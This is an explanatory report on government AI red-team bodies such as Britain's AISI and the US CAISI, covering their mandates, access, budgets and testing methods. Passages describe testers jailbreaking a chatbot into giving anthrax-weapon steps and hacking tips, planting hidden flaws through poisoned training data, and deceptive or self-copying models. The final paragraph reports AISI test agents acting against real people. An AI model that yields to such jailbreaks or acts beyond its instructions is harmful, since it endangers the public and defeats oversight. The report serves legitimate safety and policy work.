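# Government red-team bodies for AI: what they test and how their scope should change over time

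## What government red-team bodies are and which ones exist

A government red-team body is a permanent public team that tests AI systems by acting as their adversary, to find dangerous capabilities and weak protections before a real adversary does. The two best known both date from November 2023: Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and, in the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The European Union, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada and Australia have bodies with related tasks. Most of these teams have no power to compel anyone, so they depend on the access that AI companies agree to give. Most of their published work covers one model at a time.

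### Where red teaming comes from

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term "red team" to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in the early nineteenth century. Blue pieces stood for Prussia's own forces and red pieces for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, used the same colours in simulations it ran for the US government, with red for the Soviet Union. In the 1980s the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence agency, began using independent evaluators to play the role of attackers against classified computer systems. By the 1990s organisations were hiring "tiger teams" to test their own networks in much the same way.

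Another kind of red team developed in parallel to challenge plans and beliefs. After Israeli analysts failed to foresee the 1973 Yom Kippur War, Israeli intelligence set up a unit called Ipcha Mistabra ("the opposite side") to argue against prevailing assumptions. After the September 2001 attacks, the US Defense Department formed red-team units for a similar purpose, and the Army opened a school at Fort Leavenworth that taught officers to question their own planning.

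AI testers took the term "red-teaming" from cybersecurity. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes a typical exercise. The organisers tell testers what a model must not do, and the testers keep prompting it with different strategies until it does it. Less than a year after the release of ChatGPT, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted what was then the largest such exercise. Majumdar and colleagues complain that AI red-teaming still involves attacking systems but no longer questions assumptions. They have a point, and it matters more for a government than for a company. A team that only attacks the system it is given has no occasion to ask whether other systems are more worrying.

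Participants in a December 2024 CSET workshop mostly agreed that AI red teaming involves adversarial methods, though some practitioners use the term for safety testing in which nobody plays an adversary. The narrower sense is more useful for a public body because the team must then say whom it is imitating, such as a bored teenager, a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service.

### How it differs from benchmarking, auditing and licensing

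A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that yields a score, which makes it good for comparing models. A red team keeps changing its method to try to break the system, so its results are one-sided. CSET points out that red teaming can prove that a weakness exists but not that a system has none, and advises treating a result as a snapshot of what happened under particular conditions. If a team fails to break a system in a week, another team or a longer test might still succeed.

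Red teaming also overlaps with capability elicitation, drawing out the most that a model can do, and people often use the terms interchangeably. Government bodies do both, but a report has to make clear which one it measured, because a model can be very good at planning a cyberattack while its safeguards against helping with one are very hard to bypass. CSET suggests separating the two by running the same exercise on versions of the model with and without safeguards and comparing the results.

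An auditor checks a developer against a stated standard, such as the company's own safety policy, and gives an opinion, whereas a red team can find faults where no standard exists. A licensing authority grants or withholds permission. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper of what is now AISI, describes the institute as "not a regulator", rules out any aim of designating a system as safe, and leaves release decisions to others. This limited role suits red-teaming, because a test that cannot show the absence of flaws gives weak grounds for a certificate, although a licensing authority, if one existed, could reasonably treat a failed test as grounds for refusal.

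### Models, agents, safeguards and pre-deployment testing

A model is a trained network that turns an input into an output. One example is GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's involvement. CAISI assessed GLM-5.2 after its release.

An agent is a model connected to tools that acts over many steps with little human direction. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes AISI tests in which models from Anthropic and OpenAI worked through a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a skilled human about 20 hours. A model in a chat window without tools could only describe such an attack. Carrying it out requires software that runs the commands the model writes and returns the results, so that the model can choose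 the next step.

Safeguards are the training, filters and classifiers meant to stop a model from giving dangerous help. A New York Times reporter watched four AISI experts ask a chatbot for the ingredients of an anthrax weapon. When the chatbot refused, the experts used an algorithm to send it thousands of questions and prompts, and it eventually produced a list of materials and step-by-step instructions. The same team took about six hours to get hacking tips from what was then OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. The team passes such results to the developers, who try to fix the weakness and report back.

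Pre-deployment testing takes place before the developer releases a model. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Mythos but kept it from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive access, and it published its findings six days after the announcement. CAISI, which is part of the US standards agency NIST, does similar work. According to NIST's May 2026 release *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently supply versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards. Evaluators can then measure what the model can do without spending time getting past its refusals, but such a test does not measure how well those refusals hold.

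### What makes a body permanent

Permanence comes down to staff who stay, access that recurs, and tests that the team keeps and uses again.

AISI had roughly 100 employees in May 2026, drawn from the intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. Staff below the senior leadership earn up to £145,000 a year, and many could earn far more at an AI company. Beaumont (2025), then the institute's director, wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* that it had tested more than 30 advanced models by the end of 2025. In its release, NIST said CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

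Tests that a team keeps and reuses are the least visible of these assets and perhaps the most valuable. The AI Security Institute (AISI) maintains a family of open evaluation tools, including Inspect and ControlArena, which other governments, companies and academics also use. A team that runs the same tests over a long period can measure change, which a one-off event such as the DEF CON exercise cannot do, however many people attend. For example, AISI found in 2026 that recent open-weight models matched the cyber performance of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

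A body can lose these assets while keeping its name and legal basis, and CAISI came close to losing them in 2026. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, describes a division that had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The director appointed in April lost the post within days, his successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST was filling in. Unnamed former officials also told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally.

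Funding explains part of the difference between CAISI and AISI. CAISI receives $10 million a year. The Associated Press puts that at about one-eighth of AISI's annual budget, which would make AISI's budget about $80 million. The New York Times gives a much larger figure for AISI, £360 million (about $480 million), but doesn't say what period it covers. The two figures are consistent only if the larger one covers several years. In October 2026 the British government promised AISI a further £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

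### The founding of the British and American institutes

Rishi Sunak, who was prime minister at the time, traces the UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI) to a 2023 Downing Street meeting with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who told him that the pace of development had surprised even them. The government first set up a Frontier AI Taskforce, and Sunak announced AISI as its successor in November 2023 at an international summit at Bletchley Park.

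The founding paper gives three reasons why a government should do this work itself: company testing follows no common standard, outsiders cannot verify what companies report, and tests that touch national security require very sensitive knowledge that only governments hold, such as what a would-be weapons maker is missing. The last reason is the hardest to rebut. The verification problem also applies to AISI. It shares much of its own research only with certain agencies and companies, and its researchers do not learn how developers train the leading models.

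The paper listed four areas for early testing:

- dual-use capabilities, such as help with cybercrime, biology, chemistry and disinformation;
- societal impacts, including bias, privacy harms and effects on democracy;
- system safety and security, which covers attacks on safeguards;
- loss of control, for example through a model that deceives its overseers or copies itself.

The authors expected this list to grow, but in some respects it shrank. In 2025 the government changed "Safety" to "Security" in the institute's name, and Beaumont described the result as a clearer, more focused remit. In 2026 The New York Times mentioned cyberthreats, chemical and biological weapons, and the manipulation of human behaviour in its description of the institute's work.

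The American institute also dates from November 2023. It followed President Biden's Executive Order 14110 on safe and trustworthy AI, according to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*, a short history of the body by the trade publication Knowledge Hub Media. In February 2024 the Commerce Department appointed the first director of what was then called the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and directed it to focus on what he called demonstrable risks.

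A presidential order of September 2026 directed federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence", and by November the centre had changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* explains that the new term covers the same technologies as the old one for now, so the new name did not by itself change what the centre tests. Almost all of the centre's published work carries the older name, CAISI.

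### The main bodies

| Body | Founded | Parent or host | Legal powers over developers | Main test areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | November 2023 | Cabinet Office, under a transfer announced in July 2026; previously the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | None; access is voluntary | Cyber, chemical and biological misuse, safeguards, persuasion, loss of control |
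| US CAISI (now CAISSI), with the TRAINS Taskforce | November 2023 | NIST, in the Department of Commerce | None; voluntary agreements | Cyber, biosecurity, chemical weapons, foreign models and possible backdoors in them |
| EU AI Office | 2024 | European Commission | The EU's AI Act lets the Commission demand information, evaluate general-purpose models and fine their providers | Systemic risks of general-purpose models |
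| Japan AI Safety Institute | February 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency | None | Evaluation methods and red-teaming guidance |
| Singapore AI Safety Institute | 2024 | Digital Trust Centre, Nanyang Technological University | None | Testing methods, including tests in several languages |
| Korea AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | None of its own | Risk evaluation and safety research |
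| Canadian AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | None | Research on the risks of advanced AI |
| Australian AI Safety Institute | 2026 | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | None | Emerging capabilities and risks |

The British and American rows describe late 2026. The other six describe each body at its founding, and anyone relying on them should first check the body's current host and powers, which can change quickly. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) announced on 22 July that responsibility for AISI would move to the Cabinet Office from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which the government was breaking up. At the end of November, the institute's web page for *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), by its two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell,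 still placed it within the old department. Canada's institute and the American body both use the acronym CAISI.

The EU AI Office is the only body in the table that belongs to a regulator, and red teaming is one of several tools it can use to enforce a law. The others can publish, advise and persuade. Several of them do more research and guidance than red teaming, so the label "red-team body" fits AISI and CAISI best and fits less well further down the table.

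CAISI convenes the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which provides expertise the centre lacks. Its members are specialists from across the federal government who can take part in evaluations and give feedback on them. The small centre can therefore use a nuclear chemist from another agency, for example, if that agency is willing to lend one. According to the centre's own page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, CAISI is responsible for leading unclassified evaluations and coordinating with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies. The company agreements of May 2026 also allow testing in classified settings.

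The table leaves out several countries. NIST's *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations* lists France and Kenya among the ten members of an international network for the science of AI measurement. Some members have run joint testing exercises. The New York Times reports that China and India also have similar institutes.

Defence ministries have their own teams, which instead test whether an enemy could deceive or disable the AI that their forces use. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, created a programme called SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) to build a red team that could attack AI-enabled battlefield systems under realistic conditions. DARPA programmes run for a fixed term, so SABER is better understood as a prototype for a permanent team. It is unconfirmed whether SABER is still running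 in late 2026 or whether any armed service has taken over its methods. The Pentagon's central AI office still exists and has been called the Super Intelligence Office since November, according to a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik on a Pentagon announcement, *Pentagon Renames AI Unit to Super Intelligence Office* (2026).

Britain is also adding a team to respond to incidents. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) records £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate agents that have gone out of control. The unit and AISI's testers will each learn things the other needs to know, so the boundary between them is worth settling early.

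### The question of scope

All of these bodies were built around testing individual models. This was a sensible place to begin because a model has a name, a developer and a release date, and a small team can test it in the weeks before launch. But CSET argues that many of the harms that worry policymakers do not come from one model alone. How much a language model helps a hacker depends partly on the network under attack, so prompting the model alone cannot measure it. An application that draws on a search engine or a weather service can fail through those connections even if its model passes every test. Majumdar and colleagues make the same criticism and propose testing both the model and the whole system around it, from conception to retirement.

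Government red-team bodies already examine some risks beyond the model itself, though each effort covers only one kind. AISI tests agents as well as chatbots, and it worked with the security company Gray Swan on an agent red-teaming exercise that, in Beaumont's account, identified 62,000 vulnerabilities. AISI and Anthropic have also studied how a small amount of corrupted training data can plant a hidden flaw in a model. CAISI looks for backdoors in foreign models, and NIST describes an agreement under which it will support the evaluation of AI when federal agencies buy it.

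Companies now connect AI agents to one another, build them from models, software packages and datasets from many suppliers, and sell the resulting systems in dozens of countries. A failure may involve several components and several jurisdictions. A red-team body with a hundred staff, or far fewer, cannot test every combination, and in most countries it cannot require anyone to hand over the components. It therefore has to decide which systems, risks and attack routes to test next, which to drop, and what evidence should trigger a change.

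## Setting the mandate, the access and the powers

A red-team body can test only what its mandate allows it to access. The mandate is the law, order or agreement that sets what the body may do and whom it answers to. Whoever writes it must decide whether developers have to cooperate, which risks the body covers, which part of government it belongs to, who sees its results and how large its budget is. The American, British and European bodies differ on most of these points, and the American arrangements changed several times during 2026.

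### Voluntary agreements

CAISI sees unreleased models because their developers have agreed to show them. OpenAI and Anthropic entered agreements in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI brought the total to five in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. The agreements cover testing before and after release, and related research. The Commerce Department renegotiated the two older agreements to fit its own directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. NIST described CAISI as industry's main contact in government for this kind of testing. The arrangement does produce access, as CAISI had reported more than 40 evaluations by May 2026.

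A government can sign an agreement like this without waiting for a legislature, and can rewrite it when the technology changes. Cooperation also improves the tests, because engineers who want a test to work can explain a strange result, raise usage limits or supply a version of the model without its safeguards. A law that obliges a company to be helpful is hard to write.

But a developer can also decline, delay or restrict access, and the body then has no remedy. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for Congress, reports that the 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not include every frontier company. Meta was not among the five companies that had signed by May 2026. The government's own commitment can look weak too. The Commerce Department removed the section of its website describing the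 three new agreements in the same month it announced them, and gave no explanation, according to *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer.

The voluntary approach mainly restricts the testing of closed models before release and of models that a company keeps for its own staff. Nobody needs permission to test an open-weight model, and anyone with an account can probe a closed model once it is on sale, subject to the developer's terms of use. A team without any agreements could still test many models, but only after the public had access to them.

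### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 President Trump added a second voluntary scheme and gave it to different agencies. Its legal basis is Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set it up, in consultation with NIST and several White House officials. The scheme has five steps:

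1. The agencies maintain a classified benchmarking process that measures a model's advanced cyber capabilities, and they set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model under development meets that threshold.
3. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, others in the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department).
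4. If the model is covered, the developer may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

A final clause states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model.

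The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, so the government may have more than 30 days before the general public gets it. But 30 days is a maximum, and the order sets no minimum. In *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, Rosen and O'Brien collected comments from staff at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank that broadly welcomed the order. One of them, Theo Bearman, warns that outside evaluators have already struggled to reach firm conclusions in the time companies gave them. He wants longer windows and a clear expectation of what a company will do about the findings before it releases the model to others. His second request seems more important, because testing achieves little if the developer may then release the model unchanged.

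O'Brien points to another gap, in how the order covers models used inside companies. Companies use their most capable models internally first, sometimes for months, and may never release some of them. The order counts its access period back from a planned release to partners, so it is unclear how it applies to a model with no planned release. O'Brien wants the NSA to include internally used models in the benchmarking whether or not the company plans to release them.

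The agencies met the deadline, according to a White House official cited in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026), and talks on the next steps had begun by 4 August. The administration has not published the framework, so outsiders cannot check for the three weaknesses that the Congressional Research Service identified in July: major developers might stay out, the criteria might be too narrow, and the review might be too short to find anything.

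The clause on licensing limits only what the agencies may do under section 3, so the government can still use other powers to restrict models. The administration used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and a related model, Fable, and it delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. This gives developers a strong reason to volunteer for testing, but also a reason to be careful about what they show the testers, since the findings could help the government block their products.

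### Legal duties in the European Union

In the European Union, cooperation is a legal duty. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Under Article 91, it can demand documents and information from the company that provides a model. Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model itself if the documents are not enough to establish whether the provider complies, or if it is investigating a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, and it can request access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code.

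Article 93 allows the Commission to request that a provider reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Failing to give access for an evaluation is itself a ground for a fine under Article 101. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion.

These powers deal with developers who refuse to cooperate, but they do not guarantee a better test. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so the AI Office would have a weaker legal basis for demanding the early access that AISI and CAISI get by asking. Companies also behave differently when an answer can lead to a fine, and their lawyers will read every reply before the testers do. In December 2026 the powers were only four months old, too new to show whether the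 threat of a fine gives testers better access or only more paperwork.

A government that wants both kinds of access could keep its testers outside the regulator and use the regulator's powers as a fallback. AISI already works a little like this. Transformer reports that AISI's work feeds into regulatory regimes and that it partners with other agencies, including the National Cyber Security Centre, which defends British networks.

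### Which risks the mandate names

The benchmark in Executive Order 14409 covers only cyber capabilities. This was a sensible place to start, because Mythos had just shown how well a model could find and exploit security flaws, and the NSA and CISA already employ people who understand such attacks. Bearman calls the focus understandable but wants the government to also consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities, and a model's ability to speed up AI research on its own. Otherwise, he argues, the government will not see those risks until they materialise.

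A model that is poor at hacking but useful to someone building a biological weapon would fall outside the order's definition of a covered model. CAISI has less authority but a wider remit, which includes biosecurity and chemical weapons, so it could still test the model under its own agreement with the developer.

The wording also restricts what the agencies measure. The order refers to the cyber capabilities of "AI models", which, read literally, excludes the tools, software and other agents that surround a model in use. An official could probably interpret it more broadly, but a mandate should not depend on that.

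The UK narrowed its list differently. AISI's 2023 founding paper included bias, privacy harms and effects on democracy among the subjects for early tests. In February 2025 the government renamed the institute and said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes including fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute was to form a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry. Ministers added that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

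A narrow list suits a team of a hundred people, who can build deep expertise in a few subjects and reuse their tests from year to year. It also keeps the team out of political arguments about what a chatbot should be allowed to say, which could lose it the support of the next government. But the team stops testing for other harms, and nothing suggests that these became less common when the institute's name changed. Ministers were able to make the change by announcement because no statute fixed the institute's remit, and they could widen it again the same way.

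European law has the broadest definition of the three. The AI Act defines systemic risk to include foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A testing plan cannot cover all of that, and the code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025 requires developers who sign it to always assess four risks: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Combining a broad legal definition with a shorter working list is probably the better design, because officials can add to the list without new legislation.

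### A civilian or an intelligence home

An intelligence agency knows which attacks hostile states can already carry out, so it can judge whether a model adds anything to them. Its staff have security clearances and secure computers. A civilian body can recruit researchers who cannot get a clearance or do not want one, work openly with universities and foreign partners, and publish. CAISI has recruited well despite its size. Its head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, and Transformer reports that the centre is widely believed to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington.

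Trump's executive order gave the decisive role to the intelligence side of government. NIST helps to design the scheme as a consultant to the lead agencies, but it is not among those the NSA director consults before designating a model. The order does not mention CAISI.

Mingyan (Iris) Liu criticises this arrangement in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The director of the NSA helps set the standard and also decides whether a model meets it, so no outside party with the right expertise can catch an error. Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint some of its federally funded research and development centres as third-party assessors. These non-profit laboratories work for the government under long-term agreements, and they include MIT Lincoln Laboratory and a national security centre run by MITRE. The agreements restrict outside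 work, so the laboratories do not rely on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. Liu compares this to FedRAMP, the scheme under which the US government approves cloud services. She concedes that an extra assessor takes time and money but considers this manageable, since the laboratories already have the contracts, secure buildings and staff.

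Her proposal would make the assessments independent of the AI companies, but less independent of the government, because the laboratories work for the Defense Department, the NSA is part of that department, and the department would choose the assessors. The assessors would be well placed to find a technical mistake in the benchmark but less able to resist pressure for a convenient answer.

Bearman wants outside evaluators for a different reason, which is that government teams may not keep up with the number of new models. Private evaluation firms could share the work, but the Associated Press notes that AI companies can limit their access or stop using them. This would be less of a problem if the government used its own agreements to secure access for qualified outsiders.

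CAISI sits inside the Commerce Department, whose purpose of promoting economic growth can conflict with a finding that an American product is dangerous. Some members of Congress have therefore discussed moving the centre to the Department of Energy, which has national security resources and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, or to the State or War departments. Being part of Commerce also gave CAISI little say in the department's decisions. CAISI seems to have tested the model in question only days before Commerce blocked Mythos and Fable, and its director at the time, Chris Fall, was reportedly briefed on the technical facts. But according to Transformer, the outcome depended much more on a contest among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

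British testers have fewer layers between them and the top of government. When Transformer compared the two bodies, the institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's AI adviser. A former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, became the institute's interim director in September 2025. These close personal links have given the civilian institute influence without legal power, but that influence is fragile because it depends on who holds the posts.

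The White House seems to want something similar for its own testers. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a 12 October report by the news site The Information about a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the director of science and technology policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department and argued that the centre's leaders should sit closer to the people who make AI decisions.

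If the testers had too little influence over the Mythos decision, moving them closer is a reasonable remedy. It could also bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money, according to an argument reported by the Associated Press. Critics fear that officials there could alter or mute its findings to please the industry. They can point to April, when the White House removed Collin Burns, Fall's predecessor as director, after four days, apparently in part because it disliked his former employer, Anthropic. A mandate could protect the testers without keeping them at a distance, for example by giving the director a fixed term and letting the technical staff sign off the findings before any political appointee reads them.

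In October, Trump set up another centre of authority, the Super Intelligence Force. This task force is led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who has no background in the technology industry, according to AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). Its other named leaders come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the federal personnel office, and none comes from the Commerce Department. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* says the group has 120 days to report on the risks of AI and the role the federal government should play. The report is therefore due in early February 2027 if the 120 days began with the announcement. The group will also examine how the government learns of breaches and other incidents, and recommend improvements "under existing authorities". It therefore has no new power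 to compel a test, though its report could change which agency does the testing.

### Public or classified results

Secrecy has practical advantages in this work. A detailed account of how to get past a model's safeguards is useful to criminals until the developer fixes the weakness. Published test questions can end up in the training data of the next model, which then scores well without being safer or more capable. A test of weapons knowledge can reveal what the government knows. Developers may also share more if they trust the government to keep their technical details private, and the order promises confidentiality and protection of their intellectual property.

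Classification also limits the tests, because outside researchers cannot repeat a classified evaluation or point out its mistakes, and people without a clearance cannot work on it. The Congressional Research Service warns that federal systems holding sensitive model details and cyber-threat data could attract malicious actors. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, objects more broadly to treating model safety as a national security matter. He told the Associated Press that this pushes consumer protection, privacy and civil rights into the background, and that the government should explain such important decisions in public.

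The American position has become hard to follow. In June 2026 the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments, according to Transformer, and in August members of Congress began to ask why. Yet a joint report on Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model, appeared in July. On 16 October CAISI, the NSA and CISA published ten recommended practices for handling incidents in which an AI agent exceeds its instructions, according to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*.

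So the halt was not a complete ban on publishing. It may apply mainly to American models, or the Kimi report may have gone ahead because other parties were involved, but nobody in government has publicly explained why. If the administration allows reports on Chinese models but holds back those on American ones, readers will have good reason to treat the published reports as trade policy, however careful the testing was.

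A body can avoid much of this trouble by setting its publication rule before it knows any results. It could publicly promise to name each model it tests, describe the method and give the overall result within a set number of days after release, while keeping working attacks and weapons details secret. Officials who wanted to suppress an awkward finding would then have to break that promise, which is harder than quietly not publishing.

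### Budget and staff

Transformer puts CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million, made up of its regular budget and part of a $10 million loan from a government technology fund, spread over two years. It reports that AISI has more than three times as many staff and almost six times as much money, which would be nearly $90 million, a little more than the Associated Press comparison implies. If AISI has about 100 employees, CAISI has at most about 33.

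Transformer looks for evidence of what the money buys in the documents that developers publish with their models. OpenAI's document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none from CAISI. The comparison is weak evidence because the developers decide what those documents contain, and CAISI may have reported its findings privately or worked mostly on capabilities.

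A red-team body's budget directly affects its scope. Testing one model on a set of questions is fairly cheap. A simulated corporate network needs engineers to build and maintain it, and a test with many agents multiplies the computing bill. A body with 30 people will tend to stick to testing single models, even if its mandate allows more.

There is still a case for keeping a body small, because a small team has to choose its tests carefully and can leave routine checks to the developers. OpenAI, however, has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. A company lobbying for its own examiner is a little awkward, but public money is safer than fees from the companies being tested.

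The executive order provided no new money, so the agencies have to pay for the work from existing appropriations. The Congressional Research Service finds it unclear what resources they will have for the benchmarking. Trump also used the order to tell the Treasury to form a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, though the department had not specifically requested money for one in its 2027 budget. A government that assigns a new testing duty without funding it is in effect telling the testers to drop other work, and it would do better to specify which work to drop.

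### The accord and the bills in Congress

In September the administration asked the companies to monitor themselves more closely under a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). On 3 December officials and the six signatories (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) set dates for it, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum standards for its internal controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

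Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, asked the Associated Press what role government testing still has if companies set up or hire their own evaluators. It has at least two, because an auditor hired by a company cannot use classified knowledge of real attackers without the government's help and is unlikely to compare the company's model with rivals' models. A government team can do both if it gets access to all the models.

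A statute could secure that access, but the bills furthest along in 2026 would not. The AI Security and Innovation Act would write CAISI's existing functions into law and raise its funding to $20 million, the most that a House spending ceiling allows, but it would not oblige any developer to hand over a model. Transformer also describes a more ambitious draft, the Great American AI Act, which would authorise $100 million, move the centre out of NIST and put it in charge of licensing private auditors. Frontier companies would have to hire a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations. Even the smaller bill would make it harder for a hostile administration to dissolve the centre, and might help the centre recruit.

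The November 2026 elections, in which Democrats won majorities in both houses, may change what is possible. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting another bill, the FRONTIER Act. The new version would expand safety incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to have authority to halt the deployment of models that pose a catastrophic risk. The new Congress meets in January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then must start again.

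## Testing a single model

A test campaign is all the work a red-team body does on one model, from choosing it to checking that the developer has fixed the problems the testers found. In between, the testers measure what the model can do, try to break its safeguards, and watch how it behaves when nobody asks it to misbehave. Much of the published detail on running a campaign comes from AISI.

### Choosing the model and agreeing access

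In its first year, AISI concentrated on models that seemed likely to match or beat the best existing ones. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) describes the amount of computing used in training as one rough guide to identifying them. AISI conceded that this approach could miss other risky systems. For instance, a small model trained mainly on biological data might be dangerous without being near the frontier in general ability.

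The testers also need to know which version they have. Developers save a model repeatedly during training, and several of these saved copies, or checkpoints, may carry the same public name. AISI received two checkpoints of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026, and they produced different results. If a report names only "Mythos Preview", readers can't tell which checkpoint the testers used.

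Before testing starts, the two sides agree what the developer will provide. AISI considers these essential:

- the version that the developer plans to release;
- a "helpful-only" version, which follows instructions without the usual training to refuse harmful ones;
- the ability to switch safeguards on and off;
- access to fine-tuning, which means training the model further on the testers' own examples;
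- regular discussions with the engineers who know the model best, including the results of the developer's own tests.

AISI also suggests that the developer could guarantee not to log the tests, which would help keep the questions out of later training data. In return, AISI protects the developer's secrets by giving each company and each exercise a code name and restricting sensitive material to named staff.

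Enough time for testing is harder to secure. AISI's pilot approach had three tiers. Automated tests came first and took one to two weeks, including checks and reporting. If they showed a worrying jump, staff spent another one to two weeks adjusting the model's prompts and tools, developing new attacks and reading individual examples. Serious findings led to full expert red-teaming, and sometimes to experiments with human participants, which could take several weeks. If "several" means three, a model that needed all three tiers in turn would take at least five weeks, which is longer than the 30-day maximum in Executive Order 14409. A body with less time must either start the longer tests before the earlier results arrive or say in its report that it did not finish.

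The tiers have another weakness, which AISI acknowledged. If the automated tests miss a capability, nobody has a reason to start the slower ones.

AISI saves some time by writing the methods, scoring rules and a draft report before the model arrives. It calls this preregistration, a practice familiar from medical trials. This also makes it harder for testers to pick whichever measure gives the most striking result after seeing the data. AISI has also considered doing most of its testing on an earlier, similar model, but it says how similar the two must be is still an unsolved question.

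### Removing the safeguards

Testers measure capability with the safeguards off because a refusal and an inability can produce the same score. If a model declines to run a command, an automatic scorer records a failure whether or not the model could have succeeded. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, a review of 6,390 transcripts from automated tests, found refusals and faulty tool use among the quality problems.

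When the classifiers that scan a model's inputs and outputs are switched off, the model is still trained to refuse some requests, so testers also ask for a helpful-only version. AISI switches off developers' cyber classifiers and gives its test agents access to the open internet, as a capable human attacker would have. Both conditions were central to the July 2026 incident in which its agents acted against real people and organisations.

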